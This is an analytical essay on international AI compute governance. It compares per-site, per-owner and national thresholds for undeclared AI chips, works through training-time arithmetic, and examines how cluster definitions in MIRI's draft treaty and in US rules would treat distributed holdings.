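# Per-site and national thresholds for unaccounted AI chips

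## What is counted, and where a limit can be drawn

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running large AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would have governments count these chips, track where they are and check what their owners do with them. No government can expect to find every chip, so negotiators would have to agree on a tolerance, meaning the quantity of unaccounted chips that the parties accept before they treat the gap as a problem. They would also have to decide whether the tolerance applies to each building, each owner, or everything undeclared within a state's borders, because the same chips can be lawful under one of these options and a serious breach under another.

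### Why an agreement would count chips

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each step. What the finished model can do depends on how much computation the developers use and how good their methods are. Methods are hard to police because a researcher can memorise them and take them across a border, but the chips that do the computation are easier to police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It describes verification as practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and because work at the frontier takes thousands of them.

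Governments could search for data centres instead of tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, proposes doing both but puts more trust in tracking chips. A secret data centre may be difficult to detect, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many buildings so that no single one looks important. Chips, by contrast, come from a narrow supply chain that outsiders can monitor.

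The count would begin with an inventory. Either states declare their chips and inspectors visit to check the numbers, or monitors at the fabrication plants record new chips as they come off the line. Someone then has to check that the declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method, using inspectors and security cameras in the data centres, which governments could start immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. In their high-tech alternative, each chip proves its location by answering signals from servers around the world, and the delay in the answer shows roughly how far away the chip is. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

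Scher and colleagues would count existing chips as well as new ones, even though new production will soon far exceed today's stock, because they think the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share of the world total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

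### Why the count leaves a remainder

In an imaginary state, suppliers' records show one million delivered chips. Inspectors find 960,000 of them at declared sites. Export papers cover another 15,000, and certificates of destruction cover 9,000. The remaining 16,000 are unaccounted chips, which the inspectors believe to exist but cannot match to any declaration, export record or certificate of destruction. They make up 1.6% of deliveries, a gap most warehouse managers would accept in their own stock.

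Much of such a gap could be innocent. A reseller might go bankrupt and lose its sales records, or a technician might throw out a dead circuit board without recording it. Smuggling could also contribute, and Scher and Thiergart make preventing it a condition of any scheme based on physical inspection. An agreement might also include a *de minimis* exemption, which frees holdings below a stated size, such as a university laboratory's dozen chips, from declaration and inspection. Scher and Thiergart consider excluding data centres with few AI chips from monitoring, but warn that training spread over many sites makes this risky. An exemption widens the gap by design, because there are no declarations to match exempt chips to.

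The gap in a ledger can differ from the number of hidden chips. From here on, a cache means a holding of AI chips that its owner has not declared, for whatever reason. A dead circuit board can add to the gap without being in any cache. Smuggling can also put the gap in the wrong country. If a buyer takes delivery of a chip in one country and a smuggler carries it into another, the gap appears in the first country's ledger, while the ledger of the country where the chip now runs may have no gap at all. The size of a country's gap is therefore weak evidence of whether it has a secret programme.

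### From chips to training time

A raw count gives an old, slow chip the same weight as a new, fast one, so analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single NVIDIA H100 SXM, a data-centre GPU that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A chip half as fast counts as half a unit. This is a rough measure because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a group of chips can train a large model.

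Two similar abbreviations need separating. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total amount of arithmetic in a job. FLOP/s is the number of those operations that a chip can do each second. The relation between them is like that between the length of a road and the speed of a car, and it gives the time that a training run takes:

**seconds needed = training FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)**

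Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Scher and colleagues propose two limits on training that can serve as reference points. Their draft would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, they estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

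Now take 16 H100s, the largest group that the same draft would allow outside monitored facilities. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. At 50% utilisation, the assumption that Scher and colleagues also make when they estimate training costs, the group's speed is:

16 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At this rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or a little over seven days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years, and matching DeepSeek-R1 would take eight years.

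These results change in proportion to the assumptions. Using 16-bit arithmetic or halving the utilisation turns the week into two weeks and the two years into four. Doubling the number of chips halves the time, as long as utilisation does not fall. The formula does not include the size of the world's chip stock, which supports the claim by Scher and colleagues that absolute numbers are what matter. If 16,000 chips can finish a prohibited run in a day, they can do so whether they make up 1.6% or 0.16% of a country's chips.

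### A thousand caches

Suppose the 16,000 missing chips in the imaginary state are all working H100s, kept in 1,000 caches of 16 in places such as a hospital basement, a rented office and the back room of a small software firm. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the whole collection would have cost around $500 million, which a government or a large company could afford.

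Each cache on its own would take a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP and two years to complete one of 10²⁴. If all of them could work on a single model at the same 50% utilisation, the formula gives about 17.5 hours for 10²⁴ FLOP and roughly three days for a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Much of the dispute over thresholds depends on whether chips scattered like this could train a model together, which is a separate engineering question. Even without pooling, the caches could complete a thousand separate runs of 10²² FLOP every week.

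An agreement could apply a limit to these chips at three levels.

A per-site threshold applies to each facility or cluster separately. A cluster is a set of chips that a rule treats as one unit because of where they are or how they are connected. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site, each of the thousand caches is lawful. An inspector can confirm this for any one cache by counting the chips there, without knowing about the other 999.

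A limit per owner adds up everything that one person or organisation holds, wherever it is. If one ministry bought all 16,000 chips in this example, it holds a thousand times a limit of 16, but if a thousand unrelated firms and laboratories bought 16 each, nobody has broken the rule. If a company puts each cache in the name of a different subsidiary, whether it has broken the rule depends on whether the subsidiaries count as one owner. To apply the limit, inspectors would need company registers and purchase records as well as a count of the chips.

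A national ceiling, also called an aggregate threshold, applies to the sum of all undeclared chips in a state. If the ceiling is 10,000, a state with 16,000 undeclared chips is 6,000 over, regardless of who owns them or whether the owners know of each other. The ceiling is hard to apply in practice because an inspector who finds 16 chips in a hospital basement learns almost nothing about the national total. Compliance therefore has to be judged from an estimate of the number of undeclared chips.

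A site limit can catch undeclared chips that a national ceiling would miss. Suppose the same state had 9,000 undeclared chips instead of 16,000, and one company kept them all in a single hall. The state would be under its ceiling of 10,000, but the hall would hold more than 500 times a site limit of 16. At the same speed and utilisation, the company could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a quarter, without having to coordinate distant sites.

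| Level and illustrative limit | 1,000 caches of 16 | One hall of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Site: 16 | No breach | Breach |
| Owner: 16 | Breach if one body owns them all, none if each has its own owner | Breach |
| State: 10,000 | Breach | No breach |

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No treaty in force sets a tolerance for unaccounted AI chips at any of these levels, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own agreement does not yet exist. The United States and China do have a dialogue on AI, but its announced agenda is much more modest. In September 2026 the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry described the plan as talks on the risks and benefits of AI, together with a channel for communicating about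 incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already led a first session that month, as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The next session is on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The dialogue is to cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), neither of which requires counting chips.

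Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chips remain a source of friction. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote use of some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the limited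 results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, said in the same report that the two governments may first have to negotiate a threshold for how serious an AI incident must be before one side notifies the other.

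## The case for a limit on each facility

The fullest proposal for a per-site threshold is Article V of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors can enter. Smaller holdings could stay where they are, and nobody would have to report them.

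### What Article V would require

A government that joined would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, bring the chips into declared facilities and submit a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day to day. The register would list where the chips are, their type and number, their serial numbers where these exist, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any of the chips, even within the country, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for the agency's approval. A broken chip would still count as working until the agency certified its destruction.

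Most owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay in place and in private hands if inspectors could monitor it. Scher and colleagues would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of secure facilities. A university with 40 H100s, for example, would ship them to a monitored hall and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. In the United States, the government might use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

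The rules below the limit are much looser. Owners of small sets could train models without approval as long as each run stayed under 10²² FLOP. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, to notice anyone assembling a new cluster, and a separate clause forbids breaking up a large cluster to escape the rule. Scher and colleagues considered registering every loose chip and decided against it, partly because they do not expect many to remain unaccounted for once the large clusters are registered. They do not estimate how many would remain, although the exemption depends on that number being small, because a per-site rule does not limit the number of small sites.

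### Why 16

*Article V Chip Consolidation*, an earlier version of the November draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limit for the same reasons, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the limit. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as best guesses that need more study. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could change the cluster size at once in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would lapse unless the United States and China both accepted it.

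The main reason for the limit is the time a small set of chips would need for a large training run. Sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so their owners could pass the monitoring threshold fairly easily. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless and because their draft separately restricts research into better training methods. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same chips two years, which they consider impractical. MIRI's companion post on the training limits, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, adds that such a run would be longer than any before it and might be noticed.

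The limit is also meant to leave ordinary people alone. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost $500,000. By MIRI's estimate, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a hobbyist would need 48 to 160 ordinary machines to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think trying would be morally undesirable.

Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues think that finding a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy and that finding one with 10,000 is probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to be hard below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce, although they leave open a cut to 8. The limit is therefore far below the size at which they are confident of finding a hidden cluster, and MIRI concedes that a cluster of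 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". For clusters only slightly above the limit, compliance would depend largely on honest owners and diligent local authorities.

### Sixteen or sixty-four

In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter argued that 16 was too strict. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. The commenter assumed a speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip and 50% utilisation, which gives the following time for 16 H100s:

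5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,981 years

Since no run of that size had caused a catastrophe, the commenter thought it enough to keep small owners from catching up with the frontier for a few decades. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation tenfold, 16 chips would need 198 years and about 64 chips would need 50, so the limit could be 64 if the aim is 50 years.

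One of the draft's authors replied that most of the disagreement was over the size of the run that a small owner must not complete, which one side put at 10²⁴ FLOP and the other at 5 × 10²⁶, a factor of 500. The author also preferred to assume the doubled speed of 8-bit arithmetic, a much smaller difference that alone cuts the commenter's answer to about 32 chips. With 64 chips, an owner could reach the draft's prohibited level in six months. A single H100 would reach it in 32 years, so the draft would have needed a limit below one H100 to impose a 50-year delay.

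The choice between 16 and 64 therefore depends on a judgement about which models are dangerous and how long a delay is enough. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but not for choosing 10²⁴ in particular. The commenter's calculation is also weak because its tenfold allowance for better algorithms has to last 50 years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year, and at that rate the allowance would run out in about two years. A limit of 64 would therefore need the ban on research to work almost perfectly for decades.

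### Registering the largest clusters first

Article V gives governments the same 120 days for a cluster of 20 chips as for one of 200,000. Scher and colleagues also discuss an alternative, lowering the limit in steps. In one example, governments would declare and centralise every data centre above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those above 10,000 in the next 30. An appendix to the draft has a fuller and faster timetable. The last column of the table below shows how long a cluster at the lower edge of each step would need for a prohibited run.

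| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at the lower edge |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 11.7 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

The deadlines follow the last column closely. A cluster of just over 1,000 chips needs more than 11 days for a prohibited run, and inspectors would be watching it by day 10. But the deadline falls before a run could finish only near the lower edge of each step. A cluster of 900 chips could finish in 13 days, although governments would have until day 100 to find it, and a cluster of 90 could finish in a little over four months, well before the last deadline. The timetable is also hard to reconcile with Article V, which allows 120 days for everything above 16 chips. Two years looks like the more realistic figure, given how hard the authors expect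 small clusters to be to find.

The argument for going in steps is that inspectors would start where most of the chips are. Scher and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to data on AI supercomputers and found that a small number of very large sites hold most of the capacity. Governments could therefore register most chips quickly, even if most clusters took much longer. Intelligence services would have time to improve their search methods before they had to look for small sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state would also have more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres. They compare the approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

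### What an inspector can check

There are good reasons for a per-site limit, whatever the number is. An inspector who counts too many chips in a building can show the government concerned an address and a list of serial numbers. But a government accused of exceeding a national ceiling could dispute the estimate of its undeclared chips, the sales records behind it or the assumptions about broken chips, and its objections might be correct.

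A limit on each facility also lets owners check their own compliance. A hospital administrator can tell from purchase records whether the hospital has more than 16 chips. If the only limit were a national ceiling, the administrator could not tell whether the hospital's chips were part of a violation, because that would depend on what every other owner in the country had left undeclared. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits in general prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer wording. One of their examples is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

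Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors can check what the owners do with them or confirm that the chips are switched off. Other governments would also know which buildings to disable if a state broke the agreement and raced to build a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues expect this knowledge to deter states from trying.

All of this applies only to sites that somebody has already found. To confirm that a country complies with a limit of 16 per site, inspectors would have to show that no undeclared building anywhere in the country holds more than 16. They cannot show this by visiting the declared sites, just as they cannot establish the national total that way. Scher and colleagues call it a significant challenge to assure one party that another has no secret project on undeclared chips, and they rely on intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections to address it. A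 per-site limit therefore makes violations easier to prove than a national limit does, but compliance remains about as hard to prove.

### When small sites work together

The two-year margin assumes that each site works alone. The table shows how the margin shrinks if several sites train one model without losing any speed, and what the chips would cost at 2025 prices.

| Sites of 16 H100s | Total chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Price of the chips |
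|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 years | $0.5 million |
| 2 | 32 | 1 year | $1 million |
| 4 | 64 | 6 months | $2 million |
| 24 | 384 | 1 month | $12 million |
| 105 | 1,680 | 1 week | $52.5 million |

Four sites would match the 64-chip cluster that the commenter wanted to allow. With 24 sites, an owner could finish a prohibited run in a month, on hardware that many medium-sized companies could afford. Perfect pooling is unrealistic because distant sites lose time exchanging updates, but an owner can make up for some of the loss by adding sites. At half the efficiency, 48 sites would do the work of 24 perfectly pooled ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that limits on the links between groups of chips are vulnerable to advances in distributed training, so this loss may also shrink.

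Under the draft, chips that work together over a network count as one cluster, so the owner of 24 pooled sites would be in violation. But an inspector who counted the chips at any one site would find nothing wrong. To detect the violation, the inspector would need to know what the chips were doing and which other chips they were communicating with, but Article V leaves small sites unmonitored.

A single site could also break one of the draft's limits without any pooling. Besides the thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement. They count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and expect the weights of many of them to be openly available. A site with 16 H100s could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in 73 days, starting from a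 model that had already taken more computation than the site could supply in two years. When Scher and colleagues explain the choice of 16, they give training times only for the other two thresholds. To make this run take two years as well, they would have to lower the limit from 16 to fewer than two H100s.

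## How a per-site rule defines a cluster

To enforce a limit on each facility, inspectors need a definition of a cluster that tells them which chips to count together. Twenty-four chips in one room are over a limit of 16, but the same chips split between two towns may not be. Existing definitions differ widely, partly because their drafters had different purposes.

These definitions combine up to five tests. Under a location test, inspectors add up the chips in the same place. Under a connection test, they add up the chips in machines whose links carry data faster than a stated rate, usually given in gigabits per second (Gbit/s). A speed test sets a limit on how many operations per second the chips could do together, and a memory test sets a limit on how much data they could hold. Under a joint-use test, chips that work on the same job count as one cluster wherever they are. Inspectors can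 apply the first four tests by examining equipment, but for the joint-use test they also need to know how the owner uses it.

### One data centre with fast links

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told companies to report any large computing cluster that they acquired, built or owned, along with its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the rule covered any set of machines that were in a single data centre, were connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and together reached a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The connections could be indirect, so if server A had a fast link to server B, and B had one to C, A and C belonged to the same cluster.

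All three conditions had to hold, so a company with two data centres would have counted the chips in each one separately. The order also used this definition in a part about foreign customers of US cloud companies. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring the cloud companies to report certain large training runs by these customers. Until the department set its own criteria, this part covered a model only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on such a cluster. It would not have covered a customer who split the run between two data centres. A separate clause on AI developers avoided this problem by covering any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of hardware.

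In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a new definition (Federal Register, 2024). It narrowed the order's definition by raising the required connection speed to more than 300 Gbit/s, but widened it by dropping the condition about a single data centre. Under the proposal, a hall with 200 Gbit/s links could no longer have been a cluster, but two distant halls joined by a 400 Gbit/s link could have been one. The proposed rule still referred to "data center networking", although the department's summary said only "networking", so a company might have argued that a long-distance cable did not count. The department believed that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

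### From operations per second to chips

At the H100's 16-bit speed, the limit in both US texts works out as follows:

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At the doubled 8-bit speed, about 50,500 H100s are enough to reach the limit. Neither text fixed the number format, so an owner of 60,000 H100s could have been over or under the limit depending on the speed used. The Commerce Department did exclude sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's quoted speed by skipping multiplications by zero. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Otherwise, an owner could have counted the pair as one and kept about 202,000 H100s under the limit.

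To account for number formats, the definitions in Article II of Scher and colleagues' draft multiply each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the choice of format hardly matters. The limit in the US texts is about 6,300 times their limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The US government wanted reports from a few very large companies, whereas Scher and colleagues want every cluster that could finish a prohibited run in a practical time to be in a monitored facility.

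### Limits by volume and by power

US export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The volume corresponds to 400 equipment racks on 6,400 square feet of floor, and it may include the empty space between racks and the floors above or below.

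The definition has no minimum link speed, but it applies only to a "system", which the Bureau defines as items that "operate together to perform a function", so the machines must work together. The volume limit also makes density matter. An owner who spread 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing evenly over twice the space would have only 50 petaflops within any 41,600 cubic feet, even if the machines worked together as closely as before. The definition's number formats suit scientific simulation better than AI, because developers do most AI training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

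A rule could instead measure electricity. A US order of July 2025 on data-centre construction (Federal Register, 2025) defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. Outsiders can estimate power use more easily than they can count chips. But the computing speed that 100 megawatts can support rises as chips become more efficient, so a treaty limit in megawatts would loosen each year unless the parties kept lowering it.

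### Article II and the word "or"

Article II lists three ways for chips to form a networked cluster. They can be in the same place, have a total bandwidth of more than 25 Gbit/s between separate machines, or be "networked to perform workloads together". Any one of these is enough, so an owner has to avoid all three to fall outside the definition. Under the 2023 order, an owner could do so by failing just one condition, such as the requirement for a single data centre.

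Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not cross it by accident. Article II adds up the bandwidth between machines, so three servers with a 10 Gbit/s link between each pair have a total of 30 Gbit/s and form a cluster, although no single link reaches 25 Gbit/s. If ordinary internet connections also counted towards the total, a few dozen unrelated offices with 1 Gbit/s each might form one cluster. Their reason for choosing 25 Gbit/s suggests that Scher and colleagues did not intend this, but a treaty would have to state which links to add.

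The location test also needs more detail, because the draft does not define co-location. One of its examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, which suggests that the unit is a building. If three unrelated firms each rented space for eight H100s in one commercial data centre, the 24 chips would apparently form a cluster, even with no link between the firms' machines. So would 24 H100s in boxes in a warehouse. This breadth would help inspectors, who would not need to prove that anyone had connected the chips.

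Read literally, the definition is even broader, because it covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, and any 17 H100s in the world are a set. Article V rules this reading out in practice by allowing small holdings to stay where they are, but better drafting would remove the ambiguity. Neither article covers a holding of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, since Article II applies to holdings above 16 and Article V exempts those below 16. Scher and colleagues describe their prohibition as applying to more than 16, so it makes sense to treat a holding of exactly 16 as exempt.

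A set of chips forms a cluster if it exceeds the limit on either speed or memory. Article II sets both limits at 16 H100-equivalents. It defines that unit only by speed, but gives the memory limit separately as 1,280 GB, or 80 GB for each of 16 H100s. Nine chips with the speed of an H100 and 160 GB of memory each would form a cluster because they would have 1,440 GB in total, although their speed would be only 56% of the limit. If a chip were half as fast as an H100 but had the same 80 GB, an owner could have only 16 of them, although the speed limit alone would allow 32.

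Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed in general, but they included this limit to hinder illicit training across several small sites. In the simplest form of shared training, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so the memory at each site limits the model's size. 1,280 GB would hold 640 billion weights at two bytes each, but training takes several times more space because the chips also store the adjustments to the weights and other working data. The memory limit therefore restricts what a group of small sites can train, but not how many sites can join.

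### Four arrangements under four definitions

The table applies the four definitions to H100s, with speeds in 16-bit arithmetic for the two US reporting rules. The servers in two towns and the thousand caches have ordinary internet connections. Each of the two large data centres has 60,000 chips, and a dedicated fibre link of more than 300 Gbit/s joins them.

| Arrangement | Order 14110 (2023) | Commerce proposal (2024) | Export-control supercomputer | Article II |
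|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three eight-chip servers in one building | No cluster | No cluster | No | One cluster of 24 chips |
| Two of the servers in one town, the third in another | No cluster | No cluster | No | No cluster unless they work together |
| Two data centres joined by fibre | No cluster | One cluster of 120,000, if the fibre counts as data-centre networking | Probably, at each centre separately | One cluster of 120,000 |
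| 1,000 caches of 16 | No cluster | No cluster | No | No cluster unless they work together, then one of up to 16,000 |

The three servers are far too small for the US definitions. They reach only 24 petaflops even in 16-bit arithmetic, and they are slower in the formats that the export controls use. The thousand caches would also be too small for the two reporting rules even if all their chips were in one hall, because 16,000 H100s reach about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, less than a sixth of the limit. The large data centres probably qualify as supercomputers because the required density is low. If 10,000 chips stood within the 41,600 cubic feet, each would need to do 20 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 2% of an H100's 16-bit speed.

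The boundary of a cluster changes the result only when each part is below the limit and the total is above it. Under the US reporting rules, this happens with a pair of very large data centres. Under Article II, each of those data centres is thousands of times over the limit and its government has to declare it anyway, so counting them as one cluster or two makes little difference. The boundary does matter under Article II for the servers in two towns and for the caches.

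### One training run in many data centres

Epoch AI's 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues in detail that developers do not have to keep all of a training system's chips in one place. If they did, a location test would be a reasonable way to identify the system. The study describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would have about 3.7 million GPUs in total and be connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

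Each site would keep a copy of the model, process its share of every batch of training data and calculate how to adjust the weights. The sites would then pass these adjustments around the ring, combine them and update all the copies. Processing a batch would take about 4.8 seconds. Combining the adjustments would take about 0.22 seconds, including only 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel through the fibre. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

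The plan needs links of 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and 20,000 times the connection speed in the Commerce Department's proposal. But Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, so any developer that could afford to build them could also afford the network.

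By 2025, large developers had started to move towards training models across multiple sites. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model between several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft planned a network for training across several regions. Only Google's example is a finished commercial model, and its buildings were close enough together that a lawyer might still call them a single data centre. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer one large campus while they can get enough electricity for it, because distant sites mean more permits, engineering work and points of failure. Co-location is therefore still common, but a definition that depends on it can miss a training system spread across several sites.

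In Epoch AI's example, the 2023 order would have covered the sites but not identified them as one system. The smallest site, at 300 megawatts, would reach about 6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, six times the limit of 10²⁰. The government would have received reports on 23 clusters, but the order did not list links to other data centres among the details to report. To stay below the limit at every site, the developer would have to keep each one under about 50 megawatts and build more than 200 of them. A site of that size would have about 255 servers with a combined external network capacity of about 7.3 million Gbit/s, which is too little for the two links of 6 million Gbit/s that each site needs. The developer would therefore have to train a smaller model or exchange updates less often.

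None of this shows that owners of 16 chips can do the same over the internet. Epoch AI calculates that a 10 Gbit/s business connection with a delay of a tenth of a second could carry the updates for a model of at most 560 million weights in under a second. Modern large models have far more weights than that. To train one together, the caches would have to exchange much less data. Low-communication training aims to make this possible by having separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely and in compressed form.

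### Proving joint use

If the caches worked together on one model, they would be a single cluster under Article II, even if their connections were slower than 25 Gbit/s and a thousand different people owned them, because the joint-use test has no minimum speed and does not mention ownership. Article V also exempts small holdings only if their owners do not network them into a cluster.

Inspectors cannot detect joint use by counting the chips at one site, so they would need other evidence, such as internet traffic between the sites, logs of the training software, copies of the same half-trained model on several machines, or testimony from an employee. A large transfer between two offices is weak evidence on its own, because it might be a backup. If the owners encrypt the data, an observer can see how much they sent and when, but not what it was.

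The draft's better methods apply only to declared clusters, where inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, require operators to declare their workloads, and rerun some of the work to check the declarations. The international agency could also slow the links between chips in these clusters to make training easier to distinguish from ordinary use of a finished model. Inspectors could not require monitoring of an undeclared holding of 16 chips until they had shown that it was part of a cluster, but they would need monitoring to show that. They would have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers instead, and Scher and colleagues count on whistleblowers in particular to help detect newly formed clusters.

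The joint-use test could also cover harmless arrangements. For example, a chain of ten clinics with two H100s each might send medical scans to whichever clinic has a free chip. The 20 chips arguably perform a workload together, so the government would have to move them to a declared facility, although nobody is training anything. Drafters could exempt the clinics by limiting the test to training, but inspectors would then have to prove what the chips were computing as well as that they were communicating.

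## The case for a ceiling on a state's total

Under a per-site rule, inspectors who suspect that several small holdings are being used together to train one model have to prove it. A national ceiling makes this proof unnecessary because it limits the potential use of undeclared chips as well as their current use. Even chips that are idle or still in their boxes count towards it.

### What hidden chips add up to

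*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists what a government would have to check before trusting that another was following rules on large-scale AI. One check is that nobody has hidden data centres or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" that could be used for violations. The paper treats thousands of high-end chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them. By that definition, a company with 5,000 chips across 300 offices would have a cluster, but 300 unrelated firms with the same chips would not. A national ceiling would count the chips in both cases, on the reasoning that a government may be able to take over what its residents own.

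Scher and Thiergart call it "imprecise" to ask whether a particular data centre has enough chips for a large training run, because 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each might together do the work of one site with 100,000. Each of the smaller sites would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that had the chips could probably hide such a site.

A ceiling on a state's unaccounted chips limits how many its hidden sites can hold. If records account for all but 3,000 of the chips in a country, the hidden sites there can hold at most 3,000 in total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole world. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they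 take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, since a million H100s at 50% utilisation could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six days.

MIRI points out that monitoring only large data centres encourages cheaters to distribute their training over small ones. A ceiling on a state's total removes this incentive, because spreading chips over more sites doesn't change the total.

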